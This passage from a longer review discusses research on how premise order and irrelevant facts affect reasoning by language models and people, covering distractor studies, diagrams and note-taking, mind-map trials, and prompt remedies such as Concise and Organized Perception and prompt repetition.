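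By contrast, 10 distracting rules greatly reduced GPT-4-turbo's success in the 2024 experiments on premise order. However, those problems needed up to 12 rules and a complete proof, while the new ones needed four rules and a one-word answer.

Unlike the earlier test, the new one did not check the proofs. The correct answer was always "true", so a model could score 100% without finding the chain. Another part of the study suggests that this may have happened. For example, a model is told that A is true and is given rules that run from "if A then B" to "if E then F", but another premise is that C is false, which contradicts the chain. The model must then say whether F is true. Islam and colleagues counted only "indeterminate" as correct.

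The table shows scores for some of the models. The contradiction came either before or after the chain. The number in brackets is the largest number of unconnected rules tested without a contradiction.

| Model | No contradiction | Contradiction first | Contradiction last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% (128) | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% (32) | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 100% (128) | 75% | 70% |
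| Qwen3.5-9B (reasoning) | 100% (128) | 25% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 80% (128) | 55% | 90% |

The seven models without extended reasoning scored almost zero on contradictions, usually because they answered "true". Their good scores elsewhere are therefore weak evidence that they could pick out the relevant rules. The reasoning models sometimes answered "indeterminate", so their scores are more informative.

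Ignoring a contradiction is the opposite of being distracted, because the model leaves out a relevant fact. But the scoring is open to dispute, because in classical logic contradictory premises imply every statement, including that F is true, and the prompt didn't tell the models to answer "indeterminate" if the premises conflicted. Islam and colleagues acknowledge both points. The effect of the contradiction's position is also uncertain, because there were only 20 problems for each position and some models did better when the contradiction came first.

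### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

A longer chain of thought gives a model more chance to recognise that a fact is irrelevant, but also more chance to dwell on it. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) studied this with very easy questions in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. One prompt tells the model that it has a cat and a dog, then adds up to five distractors, such as a 46% probability that the cat has a certain weight. It ends by asking how many animals the model has, and the answer is always two.

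The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. They gave the models different reasoning budgets. They also had each model answer the same question five times and compared its shorter answers with its longer ones.

| Model | Larger reasoning budget | Longer answers to the same question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Fell from nearly 100% to about 85–90% | Similar fall |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No clear fall | Fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors |
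| OpenAI o3 | Stable | Slight fall, but stayed above 95% |

The budget comparison is better evidence that extra reasoning causes errors, because a model that chooses how long to reason may go wrong first and then write more while trying to recover. DeepSeek-R1's steep fall appeared only when the model chose its own reasoning length, so longer reasoning may not have caused it.

Claude Opus 4 still answered most questions correctly after its longest reasoning, so in those cases the distractors only wasted effort. When models answered incorrectly, they had often considered the simple solution but then returned to the distractors. They also tried to use every piece of information in the prompt, which many of the American undergraduates believed they themselves should do.

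Gema and colleagues suggest that models and people judge the difficulty of these questions differently. This is plausible, since few adults would struggle to count a cat and a dog, but the researchers inferred it from the models' behaviour and did not compare the models with people.

The effect depended on the kind of distractor. With irrelevant Python code, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80% as its reasoning budget grew, while o3's improved. Philosophical remarks about the objects, and two other kinds of distractor from unrelated subjects, lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. Longer reasoning also did not clearly reduce the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini or o3 on the hardest of Shi and colleagues' problems. The models used fewer than 1,000 tokens of reasoning on these problems, which left less room to reason about the distractors.

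Distractors sometimes helped. One question resembles the birthday paradox, a puzzle about the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, but the answer is just the number of rooms. Models often matched it to the paradox and began a complicated solution. Adding irrelevant sentences made the resemblance less obvious, and accuracy tended to rise, especially for o3.

Longer reasoning can also shift a model's attention between facts that all seem relevant. In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study time was the best predictor, but as Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on study time and more on sleep and stress. Giving the model examples of students with their actual grades largely corrected this.

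### Harder questions with unrelated text

Questions about cats and dogs are so easy that reasoning can do little to improve the answers. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven reasoning models on 11 existing sets of questions, including difficult mathematics and science. They added an unrelated document, an unrelated conversation, or a text that another model had written to resemble the question.

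| Model and test | Nothing added | Document | Conversation | Similar text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, competition maths | 87.7% | 81.3% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, competition maths | 76.0% | 69.8% | 69.3% | 41.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, competition maths | 93.0% | 86.7% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, science | 84.4% | 72.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, science | 81.6% | 76.5% | 76.7% | 76.3% |
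| gpt-oss-120b, science | 78.2% | 75.3% | 65.9% | 73.2% |

The maths competition has only 30 problems, so small differences there may be due to chance, but all 18 scores with added text are lower than the scores without it. The results for unrelated documents and conversations are the easiest to interpret, because text written to resemble the question might mislead a model by suggesting a wrong answer. Lee and colleagues did remove distractors that helped to solve the problem.

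Their most striking figure, an 80% fall for a small DeepSeek model, depends on their use of the harmonic mean, which gives the most weight to the lowest scores. One of this model's 11 scores fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. The ordinary average of all 11 fell from 48.5% to 26.8%, a loss of 45%.

The models also reasoned longer when a distractor was more similar to the question, but their accuracy fell. Longer distractors did not produce longer answers, which suggests that the models were assessing whether the similar text was useful, not just responding to a longer prompt.

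None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. The newest leading model in any of them is Claude Opus 4.6, which did well on the audited school maths problems, but those problems were much easier than these.

### Using a distractor or just mentioning it

A model can mention an irrelevant detail in its chain of thought without being misled by it. When counting kiwis, for example, it might mention that some are small only to explain that they still count. *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) accounts for this in its scoring. The researchers added inconsequential statements to 300 school maths problems and had GPT-4o judge whether each reasoning step was misled. Steps that mentioned the added statement but rejected it did not count as misled.

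*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found that reasoning models generally mentioned irrelevant parts of an image more often than the models they were built from. The reasoning models mentioned these parts more in wrong answers than in correct ones, often as evidence for the wrong answer. Reasoning models tend to write more, so they have more chances to mention anything in the image. That could explain some of the difference between the two kinds of model, but not why the reasoning models treated irrelevant details as evidence.

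Distraction doesn't always lengthen a model's reasoning. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that adding more visual distractors barely changed the length of the reasoning. The researchers suggest that distractors in an image, unlike those in a text prompt, don't give the model more material to reason about. They acknowledge that an irrelevant object could influence the answer without appearing in the written reasoning.

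### Losing relevant facts in a long input

Even if a model never uses a distractor, enough irrelevant material may make it fail by causing it to miss the information it needs. The tests with Prolog showed a simple case of this, in which models became worse at checking whether a fact was in the prompt as the prompt grew longer.

*The First Drop of Ink* (2026) tried to separate the effect of length from the effect of what the distractors contain. The researchers started with about 128,000 tokens of distractors and removed them in stages until 27,000 tokens remained. One version started with 80% highly distracting material and 20% random material, and they removed the highly distracting part. The other started with the reverse mixture, and they removed the random part. The two versions were equally long at every stage, but the first ended with mostly random material and the second with mostly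 highly distracting material.

At 27,000 tokens, models did better when almost all the remaining material was random, so the content of the distractors mattered. But once more than a small share of the input was highly distracting, most of the improvement came from shortening it, and the exact mixture mattered less. Removing irrelevant passages may therefore help a model mainly by shortening its input.

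## How notes, diagrams and mind maps help people reason

In most of the experiments on premise order, people had to remember the premises, but in everyday life they can usually keep the facts in front of them and write things down. A written note keeps a fact available without taking up working memory. The writer can also place related facts together, use their position to show a relation that no sentence states, and leave out what isn't needed.

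### How a diagram reduces searching

In the classic account of these benefits, *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, Larkin and Simon (1987) point out that a list of sentences and a diagram can contain the same information but differ in how much work it takes to reach a conclusion. They divide this work into search (finding the facts needed to apply a rule), recognition (noticing that the facts fit the rule) and inference (drawing the conclusion).

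One of their examples is a physics problem about two weights hanging from a system of ropes and three pulleys. The text lists what hangs from what, and the solver has to work out how heavy the second weight must be to balance the first. It takes seven simple steps to find that the second weight must be five times as heavy. For instance, if a single rope holds up a weight of 1, its tension is 1, and the tension is the same on the other side of the pulley.

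Larkin and Simon calculated that a solver going through a list of the facts one at a time would check 138 items. The first step alone took 25, because the solver has to make sure that no other rope in the list holds up the first weight. A diagram puts every rope that holds up a weight next to that weight. The solver moves from each part to a neighbouring one, with at most two places to go next, and any wrong choice fails immediately. The physics rules are the same in both cases, so the diagram saves work by reducing search.

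These figures come from a step-by-step analysis, not an experiment. Real readers remember some of what they have read, so they would probably need fewer checks.

Diagrams can also reveal facts that a text leaves unstated. If someone draws two parallel lines and a third line crossing both, the drawing shows eight angles that were not in the description. But a diagram only helps people who know how to use it. Larkin and Simon suggest this is why physics professors complain that students refuse to draw diagrams. Beginners also draw unhelpful ones, for example by including a force that acts on one railway car in the diagram for another.

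### Turning a shuffled list into a line

Here is the height puzzle again, with its premises shuffled and both irrelevant facts included. The solver writes taller people further to the left.

| Sentence | On paper afterwards |
|---|---|
| Lena is taller than Jack. | Lena – Jack |
| Omar plays the cello. | No change |
| Ruth is taller than Omar. | Lena – Jack, and separately Ruth – Omar |
| Jack was born in May. | No change |
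| Omar is taller than Lena. | Ruth – Omar – Lena – Jack |

The solver reads each sentence once and ends up with the same line as someone who started with the forward order. The two unconnected pairs stay on the paper, so the solver doesn't have to remember them or guess how they fit together. The solver leaves out the cello and the birthday because they don't belong on a line of heights.

The saving grows with the number of premises. Suppose a reader has a printed list but can't write anything down. They follow the chain from the tallest person to the shortest, each time searching down from the sentence they just used for the one about the next person, and returning to the top when they reach the end. With 20 premises, they check 20 sentences if the list is in forward order and about 200 on average if it is in random order. Someone drawing the line reads 20 sentences in either case, although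 they also have to find the right names on the paper.

A line doesn't exclude every distractor. Suppose the puzzle also said that Omar is taller than Pia. Pia is irrelevant to the question about Ruth and Jack, but she belongs on the line and could go anywhere to the right of Omar. Three lines are then possible, and a solver who draws only one assumes an order that doesn't follow from the premises.

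### Diagrams that show the alternatives

In *How Diagrams can Improve Reasoning*, Bauer and Johnson-Laird (1993) studied problems that are hard mainly because people must keep track of several possibilities. In one problem, Raphael is in Tacoma or Julia is in Atlanta (or both), and Julia is in Atlanta or Paul is in Philadelphia (or both). Five situations fit these premises. In four of them, Julia is in Atlanta, and each man may or may not be in his city. In the fifth, Julia is not in Atlanta, so both men must be in their cities. The correct conclusion is that Julia is in Atlanta, or Raphael is in Tacoma and Paul is in Philadelphia. Changing "or both" to "but not both" in each premise leaves only two situations.

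In the first experiment, the diagrams showed people inside ovals that stood for cities, and used a box to mean "or both". These diagrams didn't help. Participants drew correct conclusions from 28% of the diagrams and 32% of the verbal problems. They still had to interpret the symbol and imagine the alternatives.

The second experiment used a different kind of diagram, in which shapes representing people could fit into slots representing cities along a path. Students had to think of the ways to complete the path and could see that a shape might be in its slot or out of it. The researchers tested 48 students on four problems each, with half of the students given equivalent problems about electrical circuits.

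| | Diagrams | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Correct conclusions | 74% | 46% |
| Average time | 99 seconds | 135 seconds |

The difference between the two experiments suggests that a diagram helps when it shows the alternatives, not merely because it is a picture. However, the researchers gave the students ready-made diagrams. Someone drawing their own must first work out what the alternatives are, which may be the hardest part of the problem.

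### What children write when they can take notes

Demiddele, Heyman and Schaeken (2020), in *Schoolchildren’s transitive reasoning with the spatial relation ‘is left/right of’*, let people make their own notes. They tested 348 children aged about 8 to 12 in Flanders, in two experiments. Each child solved 24 printed problems about the positions of clothes, eight of each of these types:

| Premises | Possible rows | Question | Right answer |
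|---|---|---|---|
| The cap is somewhere to the right of the trousers, and the skirt is somewhere to their left. | skirt–trousers–cap | Skirt and cap? | The cap is to the right |
| The same, and the jacket is to the left of the trousers. | jacket–skirt–trousers–cap or skirt–jacket–trousers–cap | Skirt and cap? | The cap is to the right |
| The same three premises | The same two rows | Skirt and jacket? | None of the above |

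A child who draws only one of the two possible rows will still get the second type right, but not the third.

Some classes had blank space under each problem, and the experimenter told them they could take notes if they thought it would help. The other classes could not take notes. Both groups could see the premises throughout, so any benefit of notes had to come from more than storing the facts.

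The first experiment involved 216 fourth- and sixth-graders. Children who could take notes did so on 80% of problems, and the notes were always spatial layouts. Most children wrote the names of the clothes in position, while some drew the clothes. Nobody had told them to do this. The researchers took this behavior as evidence that the children also pictured the arrangement in their heads, as mental model theory holds. Overall, 73% of the notes matched the premises, and sixth-graders were more accurate (81%) than fourth-graders (61%).

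The table below converts the researchers' estimates for both experiments into changes in the odds of a right answer. A value of 2 means the odds doubled, which would raise a score from 50% to 67%. A value below 1 means children did worse when they could take notes.

| Problem type | Experiment 1, grade 4 | Experiment 1, grade 6 | Experiment 2, grade 3 | Experiment 2, grade 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
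| One possible row | 2.2 | 2.9 | 1.1 (not significant) | 7.0 |
| Two rows, same answer | 1.8 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Two rows, nothing follows | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 (not significant) | 1.7 |

In the first experiment, notes helped when a single row was enough to answer the question and hurt when it wasn't. Only six of the 1,224 notes that children made on problems with two possible rows showed more than one possibility, and the children answered all six of those problems correctly. All but one of the children who could take notes scored 16 out of 24 or less. A child who always drew one correct row and read the answer from it would score exactly 16.

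### Why notes made some answers worse

Demiddele and colleagues suggest that children are tempted to stop once they have written down a row that fits the premises. If limited working memory were the only reason people consider just one arrangement, notes should have helped most with the problems that required two. The researchers propose that children also need the self-control to keep looking and the inclination to consider alternatives, but measured neither.

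The scoring may explain part of the harm. Children were supposed to choose "none of the above" if there were several possibilities, but also if they didn't know the answer. A confused child could therefore get the third type of problem right by accident, and notes would make this less likely by removing some of the confusion.

The researchers checked for this by looking at wrong answers to the other two types. When they made a mistake, children with and without notes were about equally likely to choose "none of the above". But children without notes made more mistakes, so they probably chose that option more often overall. Some of their apparent advantage on the third type may have been luck.

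In the second experiment, with 132 third- and sixth-graders from other schools, the instructor also showed the class an example with two possible arrangements. Now 76 of 747 notes (10%) on problems with two possible rows showed more than one possibility. Most of these children added an arrow or an arc to the first row, or wrote one item twice, instead of drawing a second row. Notes now helped sixth-graders slightly even on problems where no conclusion followed, but they still did only about as well as guessing on those.

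The extra example probably helped, but comparing the experiments does not isolate its effect. The sixth-graders in the second experiment did better on all three types of problem, including those with only one possible row, so they may have been stronger pupils. The researchers also assigned whole classes to the two conditions, so differences between classes could have affected the results within each experiment.

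### Mind maps, concept maps and argument maps

A row of clothes or names suits problems about position or height. Teachers also recommend more general kinds of diagram, which differ in what their lines mean:

| Kind of note | Layout | What the lines mean |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary notes | Words or sentences, usually from top to bottom | Often no lines |
| Mind map | Branches spreading from a central topic, often with colours and pictures | One idea belongs under another |
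| Concept map | Ideas in boxes, often with the most general at the top | A labelled relation, such as "slows" or "is a type of" |
| Argument map | A claim with reasons and objections attached | Support or opposition |

A mind map of the height puzzle would therefore need something extra to show who is taller than whom, because grouping the facts about each person doesn't put the people in order.

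Most research on these maps concerns learning from lessons or texts, not solving puzzles. Studies usually report an effect size in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. An effect of 0.5 means the average person in the map group scored higher than about 69% of the comparison group.

For concept maps, Clearing House Unterricht's *Learning with concept maps* (2023) breaks down the results of a meta-analysis by Schroeder and colleagues, which combined 142 comparisons and found an average effect of 0.58. The effect depended heavily on what the other students were doing:

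| Comparison group | Effect of concept maps | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Lecture or discussion | 1.05 | 37 |
| Making or studying outlines | 0.48 | 8 |
| Making or studying lists | 0.43 | 13 |
| Writing text | 0.39 | 13 |
| Studying text | 0.29 | 44 |

Comparing maps with lectures exaggerates the diagram's contribution, because students who draw a map also work actively with the material. The smaller effects against outlines and lists are better evidence for the map format, because outlines and lists also organise material. Students gained more in studies where they constructed maps (0.72) than in studies that used ready-made ones (0.43). A newer meta-analysis of 37 studies, *Concept mapping in STEM education* (2025), found a similar average effect of 0.63 on achievement in science and related subjects.

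These are mainly effects on how much students learned, so they don't show that a concept map helps someone reach a valid conclusion from shuffled premises.

### Mind maps and recall

Trials of mind maps have produced mixed results for recall. In *Does the mind map learning strategy facilitate information retrieval and critical thinking*, D'Antoni, Zipp and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 131 new medical students in the US to make either mind maps or their usual notes. The students read a 394-word passage about cacti and similar plants. The mind-map group then had a 30-minute lesson on the method, while the other group had a break. Both groups had 25 minutes to take notes on the same passage. The researchers then collected the notes, gave the students a short maths quiz to clear their minds, and asked ten questions about the passage.

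The mind-map group averaged 7.64 correct answers and the ordinary-notes group 7.85, a difference that was not significant. The mind-map group had done slightly better on a quiz before taking notes, but improved significantly less than the other students. Its members were using an unfamiliar technique, while the other students had practised theirs for years, so this was a hard test for mind maps. The researchers also cite an earlier trial by Farrand and colleagues in which mind maps had a clear advantage after a week.

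*Efficacy of mind maps and concept maps in enhancing academic performance* (Aljamal, Alawneh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed six randomised trials with medical students. Four found higher scores with maps, and two found no significant difference. In one of those two, 64 students either used a mind map to learn a 1,500-word passage or simply read it. Immediately afterwards, the mind-map group scored 9.0 and the reading group 8.7, but the mind-map group had started higher (3.5 against 2.6).

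Much larger effects appear in Dai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of mind mapping versus lecture-based learning in medical education*. This meta-analysis combined 52 randomised studies of 3,312 trainee doctors in China. The researchers also estimated what the effects would be if studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished:

| Outcome | Effect | After correction |
|---|---|---|
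| Tests of theoretical knowledge | 1.45 | 0.84 |
| Analysis of medical cases | 1.34 | 0.87 |
| Practical procedures | 1.68 | 0.95 |
| Clinical reasoning, from questionnaires | 1.96 | 1.01 (not significant) |

Dai and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as very low. Only one of the 52 studies used blinding, and 30 combined mind maps with another teaching method, such as simulations. All of them compared mind maps with lectures, and concept maps also showed their largest effect when compared with lectures. The benefit was largest in exams of practical procedures, which seem the least likely of the three kinds of exam to depend on a diagram. This makes it more plausible that other differences in teaching or marking contributed to the results.

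### Mind maps and reasoning

The evidence from reasoning tests is weaker. D'Antoni and colleagues gave their students a 33-question test of critical thinking before and after the session. Average scores barely changed in either group, from 24.07 to 23.97 with mind maps and from 23.41 to 23.47 with ordinary notes. The deduction questions showed no significant difference either.

The students mapped a passage about cacti and then answered questions about health care, so this result does not show whether mapping a problem helps people solve it. The trial tested whether a single session of mind mapping improves reasoning in general, which would be surprising.

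Longer courses may have larger effects. *The Effectiveness of Mind Maps as an Instructional Approach* (De Jesus, 2024), a meta-analysis of studies on critical thinking, found an average effect of 1.54 for courses lasting 4 to 12 weeks. But many of the studies used non-standardised tests, for which the average effect was 0.96. A test that teachers write for their own course may reward whatever the mapping group practised.

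*Irrelevant information in geometry questions* (Nguyen, 2025) reports an experiment that combined visual aids with irrelevant information. People solved geometry problems written as text, with or without unneeded facts and with different kinds of visual representation. The unneeded facts lowered accuracy. The visual representations had no effect on accuracy and didn't reduce the harm from the unneeded facts. This is evidence against the idea that any picture protects people from distraction, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from notes that people make to select the relevant facts.

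### Do people organise the facts first?

In *Concise and Organized Perception Facilitates Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2023) state that disordered and irrelevant content doesn't significantly lower people's performance. They say this is because people first pick out what matters and put it in order, for example in a mind map. This idea inspired their method of reorganising a prompt before a language model answers it.

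Liu and colleagues support the claim with two studies of premise order, by Girotto and colleagues and by Dekeyser and colleagues, neither of which examined mind maps or irrelevant facts. Girotto's team found that order did affect people's success with modus tollens, while Dekeyser's team studied which premise people prefer to start with. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu's team cites both studies as evidence that models' difficulties match human preferences. A preference for one order is not evidence that people cope well with the others, and if anything suggests that they don't.

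Other evidence contradicts the general claim. The continuity effect shows that disordered premises can greatly increase errors when people have to remember them. Irrelevant facts have hurt performance in some studies, including Nguyen's, though not in all.

The claim that people organise information first has more support, at least when they have paper. Larkin and Simon report that everyone they had seen attempt the pulley problem drew a sketch. The Flemish children also drew layouts without being told to, although the blank space and the experimenter's remark encouraged them to write something.

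People seem to draw whatever suits the problem, such as a row or a sketch of pulleys. Mind maps are a poor example of this habit. D'Antoni and colleagues studied 131 American medical students, none of whom preferred to study with mind maps. They found nothing resembling a mind map or a concept map in the ordinary notes.

An adult with a printed puzzle, a pencil and enough time might still do almost as well with shuffled premises as with ordered ones. None of these studies compared ordered and shuffled premises with and without notes, so they did not test this.

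### An experiment that would test the claim

A direct test would give people the same printed problems in forward and shuffled order, with and without irrelevant facts. Researchers would randomly assign people to take no notes, take notes freely, or draw mind maps after several practice sessions. Everyone would keep the premises in view, so that people who took notes or drew maps would not gain an advantage just by having a record of the facts.

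The result to look for is not just a higher score with notes. Notes protect people from disorder only if they reduce the cost of shuffling. These invented scores show the difference:

| Group | Forward order | Shuffled order | Cost of shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Notes that help equally in both orders | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Notes that protect against disorder | 90% | 85% | 5 points |

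The researchers would make the same comparison for irrelevant facts. If the free-notes group did as well as the mind-map group, the protection would come from writing things down in general rather than from mind maps in particular.

The problems would have to be hard enough that people with notes still made mistakes in forward order. Otherwise, scores could be close to 100% in both orders even if shuffling made the problems harder. Recording time would help reveal that added difficulty, since people might avoid errors by spending several extra minutes rearranging the facts. Some problems should also have no definite answer, because the Flemish children's notes did the most harm on such problems.

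Such an experiment would need many participants. If each condition has a separate group, detecting a difference between two drops in performance takes about four times as many people as detecting a single drop of the same size. Researchers would also have to give the same problems to language models to test the contrast that Liu and colleagues draw between people and models.

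## How reorganising the prompt and other remedies help models

A person can rewrite a shuffled puzzle in order before solving it. Researchers have tried to help language models in a similar way, by changing either the prompt or the model. Several of these remedies clearly helped models that answered with little or no reasoning. There is less evidence for models that reason at length, and it is more mixed.

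### Concise and Organized Perception

Liu and colleagues, who argued that people cope with disorder by organising the facts first, turned this idea into a method called Concise and Organized Perception (COP). The model rewrites the problem before solving it. One of the worked examples in their prompts asks how tall the shortest tree is, given six premises:

1. The middle tree is two-thirds as tall as the tallest tree.
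2. A burger costs $5, french fries $3 and a soft drink $3.
3. There are three trees in the town square.
4. The tallest tree is 150 feet tall.
5. George is about to celebrate his 25th birthday.
6. The shortest tree is half as tall as the middle tree.

| Step | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Link | The model looks for premises that follow on from each premise | 3 → 4, 4 → 1, 1 → 6 |
| Build a tree | The model starts from the question and collects the linked premises that bear on it | 3 → 4 → 1 → 6 |
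| Drop | Unconnected premises fall away | 2 and 5 are gone |
| Rewrite | The remaining premises go into the order of use | 3, 4, 1, 6 |

The model then solves a four-sentence problem. The middle tree is 150 × 2/3 = 100 feet tall, so the shortest is 50 feet tall. Liu and colleagues call the tree of premises a mind map, although in this example it has only one branch. If a logic problem has several branches, each a possible route to the answer, the model tries them one at a time until it gets a definite answer.

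The researchers compared COP with ordinary chain of thought on two main kinds of problem. The first kind was 600 logic problems with proofs of up to five steps, built from rules such as "If something eats the tiger then it eats the bear". The second was 132 school maths problems with shuffled sentences and two or three irrelevant ones.

| Model | Proofs, chain of thought | Proofs, COP | Maths, chain of thought | Maths, COP |
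|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.3% | 96.5% | 83.3% | 84.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.7% | 94.5% | 85.6% | 86.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.5% | 83.5% | 72.7% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.3% | 77.7% | 43.2% | 52.3% |

The gains on proofs were large for every model. On maths, GPT-4o solved only two more problems than before and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only one more, gains that could easily be due to chance. All these models are now several generations old.

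COP gives the model extra calls as well as a tidier prompt, so either could explain the gains. In a smaller check on 196 proof problems, the researchers used the known proofs to rewrite the prompts themselves, without extra calls to the model. Accuracy still doubled, from 35.9% to 71.9%, so the improvement came from the prompt.

Doing the steps separately also seems to matter. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 examples and asked it to reorder and filter the premises in one go, it scored 53.2% on the proofs, about the same as with chain of thought (53.5%). With the full method, it scored 88.7%.

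COP used an average of 3.9 calls and about 2,400 tokens per five-step problem. LAMBADA, an earlier method that searches backwards from the statement to be proved, used 24.7 calls and about 21,900 tokens, while ordinary chain of thought needs only one call.

### When the tree leaves out a needed fact

To find out where COP goes wrong, Liu and colleagues compared two results for GPT-3.5. With COP, it solved 71 of the 132 disordered maths problems. With chain of thought, it solved 91 of the original problems, which were in their normal order and had no added sentences. It solved 35 problems only in their original form and 15 only with COP. The researchers sorted the 35 failures by cause:

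| What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
| The model linked a needed premise to nothing | 13 |
| The model discarded a needed premise while building the tree | 10 |
| The model left a premise out of its list of links | 2 |
| The model put the premises in an unhelpful order | 10 |

One failure involved a problem in which Grandpa is full after 75 large jelly beans or twice as many medium ones. Three small beans equal one medium bean, so he can eat 75 × 2 × 3 = 450 small beans. The model didn't link the sentence about the 75 beans to any other, so that sentence was missing from the rewritten problem, which then had no solution.

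COP otherwise filtered well, removing 313 of the 322 irrelevant sentences. But removing a needed fact is a more serious error than leaving in a distractor, because a model can still ignore the distractor but can't recover the missing fact.

Explicit rules suit the method because they show which premises belong together. A rule that ends with "it eats the bear" leads to any rule that begins with "if something eats the bear". For the proofs, the model also rewrote each rule as a list of conditions and consequences, which made the links easier to find. The wording of the jelly-bean problem doesn't connect the sentences as clearly. The model has to understand the problem to see that the 75 beans set a limit on the small ones, and understanding the problem is most of the work of solving it.

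Grouping related premises may not always help either. In the tests of logical statements that must all be true together, models did better on one type of puzzle when the premises were in random order.

### Telling the model to ignore irrelevant facts

The easiest remedy for distraction is to tell the model in the prompt that it can ignore irrelevant information. In the 2023 tests that added an irrelevant sentence to maths problems, this instruction raised Codex's accuracy with chain of thought from 72.4% to 77.8%. Liu and colleagues found no consistent benefit in later models. On their disordered maths problems, the instruction raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 43.2% to 50.0%, left GPT-4o's at 83.3% and lowered Qwen2 72B's from 78.8% to 72.0%.

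One weakness of this instruction is that it doesn't identify the irrelevant facts. *Instructing Large Language Models to Identify and Ignore Irrelevant Conditions* (Wu, Shen and Jiang, 2024) adds that step. In one of its problems, Steve is 5 feet 6 inches tall and grows 6 inches, Mary is 5 feet tall, and the question is how tall Steve is in inches. A small program first measures how similar each fact is in meaning to the question and to the other facts, and flags those with low similarity. It flags Mary's height, but also the 6 inches that Steve grows, which is needed for the answer. A language model then checks each flagged fact, and its verdicts go into the prompt.

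This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 5.1 and 7.8 percentage points on two sets of problems with added irrelevant sentences. It also raised accuracy by 8.1 points on a standard set of addition and subtraction problems and by 9.2 on a set of competition problems, so some of the benefit may come from making the model consider the facts twice, whether or not any are irrelevant. The method requires an extra call for every flagged fact.

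A similar instruction can help with images. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* tested a prompt that told models to base their reasoning only on the target object. With this prompt, accuracy rose in every model and mentions of distractors fell, but the paper describes the accuracy gain as somewhat limited.

### Having the model rewrite the evidence first

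*System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023) proposed a simpler form of rewriting than COP. The model first rewrites the prompt without the irrelevant parts, then answers from the new version. This takes two calls and does not fix the order. When Liu and colleagues tried it with GPT-4o, it was less accurate than chain of thought on both the disordered maths problems (74.2% against 83.3%) and the proofs (73.3% against 77.3%). This is probably because the rewritten version sometimes lost or changed a fact that mattered.

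Paruchuri and colleagues tested rewriting on two newer models in 2026. They asked Gemini-Pro 3.1 and Gemini-Flash 3 to put the evidence into a standard form before answering, which is the strategy that Tversky and Kahneman described for satisfying invariance. This is the share of items on which the answer changed across six orders:

| Model and test | Without rewriting | With rewriting |
|---|---|---|
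| Gemini-Pro, medical passages | 30% | 18% |
| Gemini-Flash, medical passages | 26% | 30% |
| Gemini-Pro, academic multiple choice | 10% | 9% |
| Gemini-Pro, everyday multiple choice | 6% | 7% |
| Gemini-Pro, maths with images | 29% | 29% |
| Gemini-Flash, maths with images | 35% | 35% |

Each result comes from only 50 or 100 items, so differences of a few points mean little. Only Gemini-Pro on medical passages improved clearly. It did not improve in the same way on images, even though its flip rate there started about as high. This may be because a written summary leaves out visual details that decide the answer, but the experiment didn't test this.

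Combining remedies raised the flip rate. When the researchers followed the rewriting with several passes over the evidence and had the model reconcile the results, the rate on medical passages reached 29% for Gemini-Pro and 40% for Gemini-Flash. A short warning about order also raised the flip rate, by an average of two percentage points across five models.

### A template inside a longer prompt

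A remedy that works in a short prompt may also fail in a real product, where it competes with other instructions. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) studied this with a single trick question, in which someone who wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there.

Jo used a template that asks the model to describe the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order. With the template in a 10-line prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 20 trials, and in all 100 trials of a follow-up. Jo also tested it in an interview-coaching app's prompt of more than 60 lines, where the model answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

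The longer prompt also included the instruction "lead with specifics", which encouraged the model to answer before it reasoned. In one trial, it began with "Short answer: Walk" and then worked through the template, correctly noting that the car had to be at the car wash. Jo concluded that complex prompts dilute structured reasoning. But the two prompts differed in both length and instructions, so the failure may have come mainly from the demand for an early answer. The model's extended reasoning was also turned off, so it could not reason before answering.

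### Repeating the prompt

Another remedy is to send the whole prompt twice in the same message. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested this in early 2025 on seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the models did not reason step by step, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and never significantly lowered it. The threshold for significance was lenient, but chance alone would produce only three or four such improvements.

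Repeating the prompt helped more when the answer options came before the question than after it. The largest reported gain was on an artificial task, finding the 25th name in a list of 50, where repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21.3% to 97.3%. Adding full stops to make the prompt equally long did not help, so the benefit came from the repeated content.

Repeating the prompt doubles the input but doesn't make the model's answers longer. Most responses took no more time, although the Claude models slowed down on very long requests. Repetition doesn't change the order of the facts or remove any distractors.

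### Averaging over several orders

If a model favours one position, researchers can put every option in that position once and average the results. Suppose a judge would give answer A a score of 6 and answer B a score of 7, but adds 2 points to whichever comes first:

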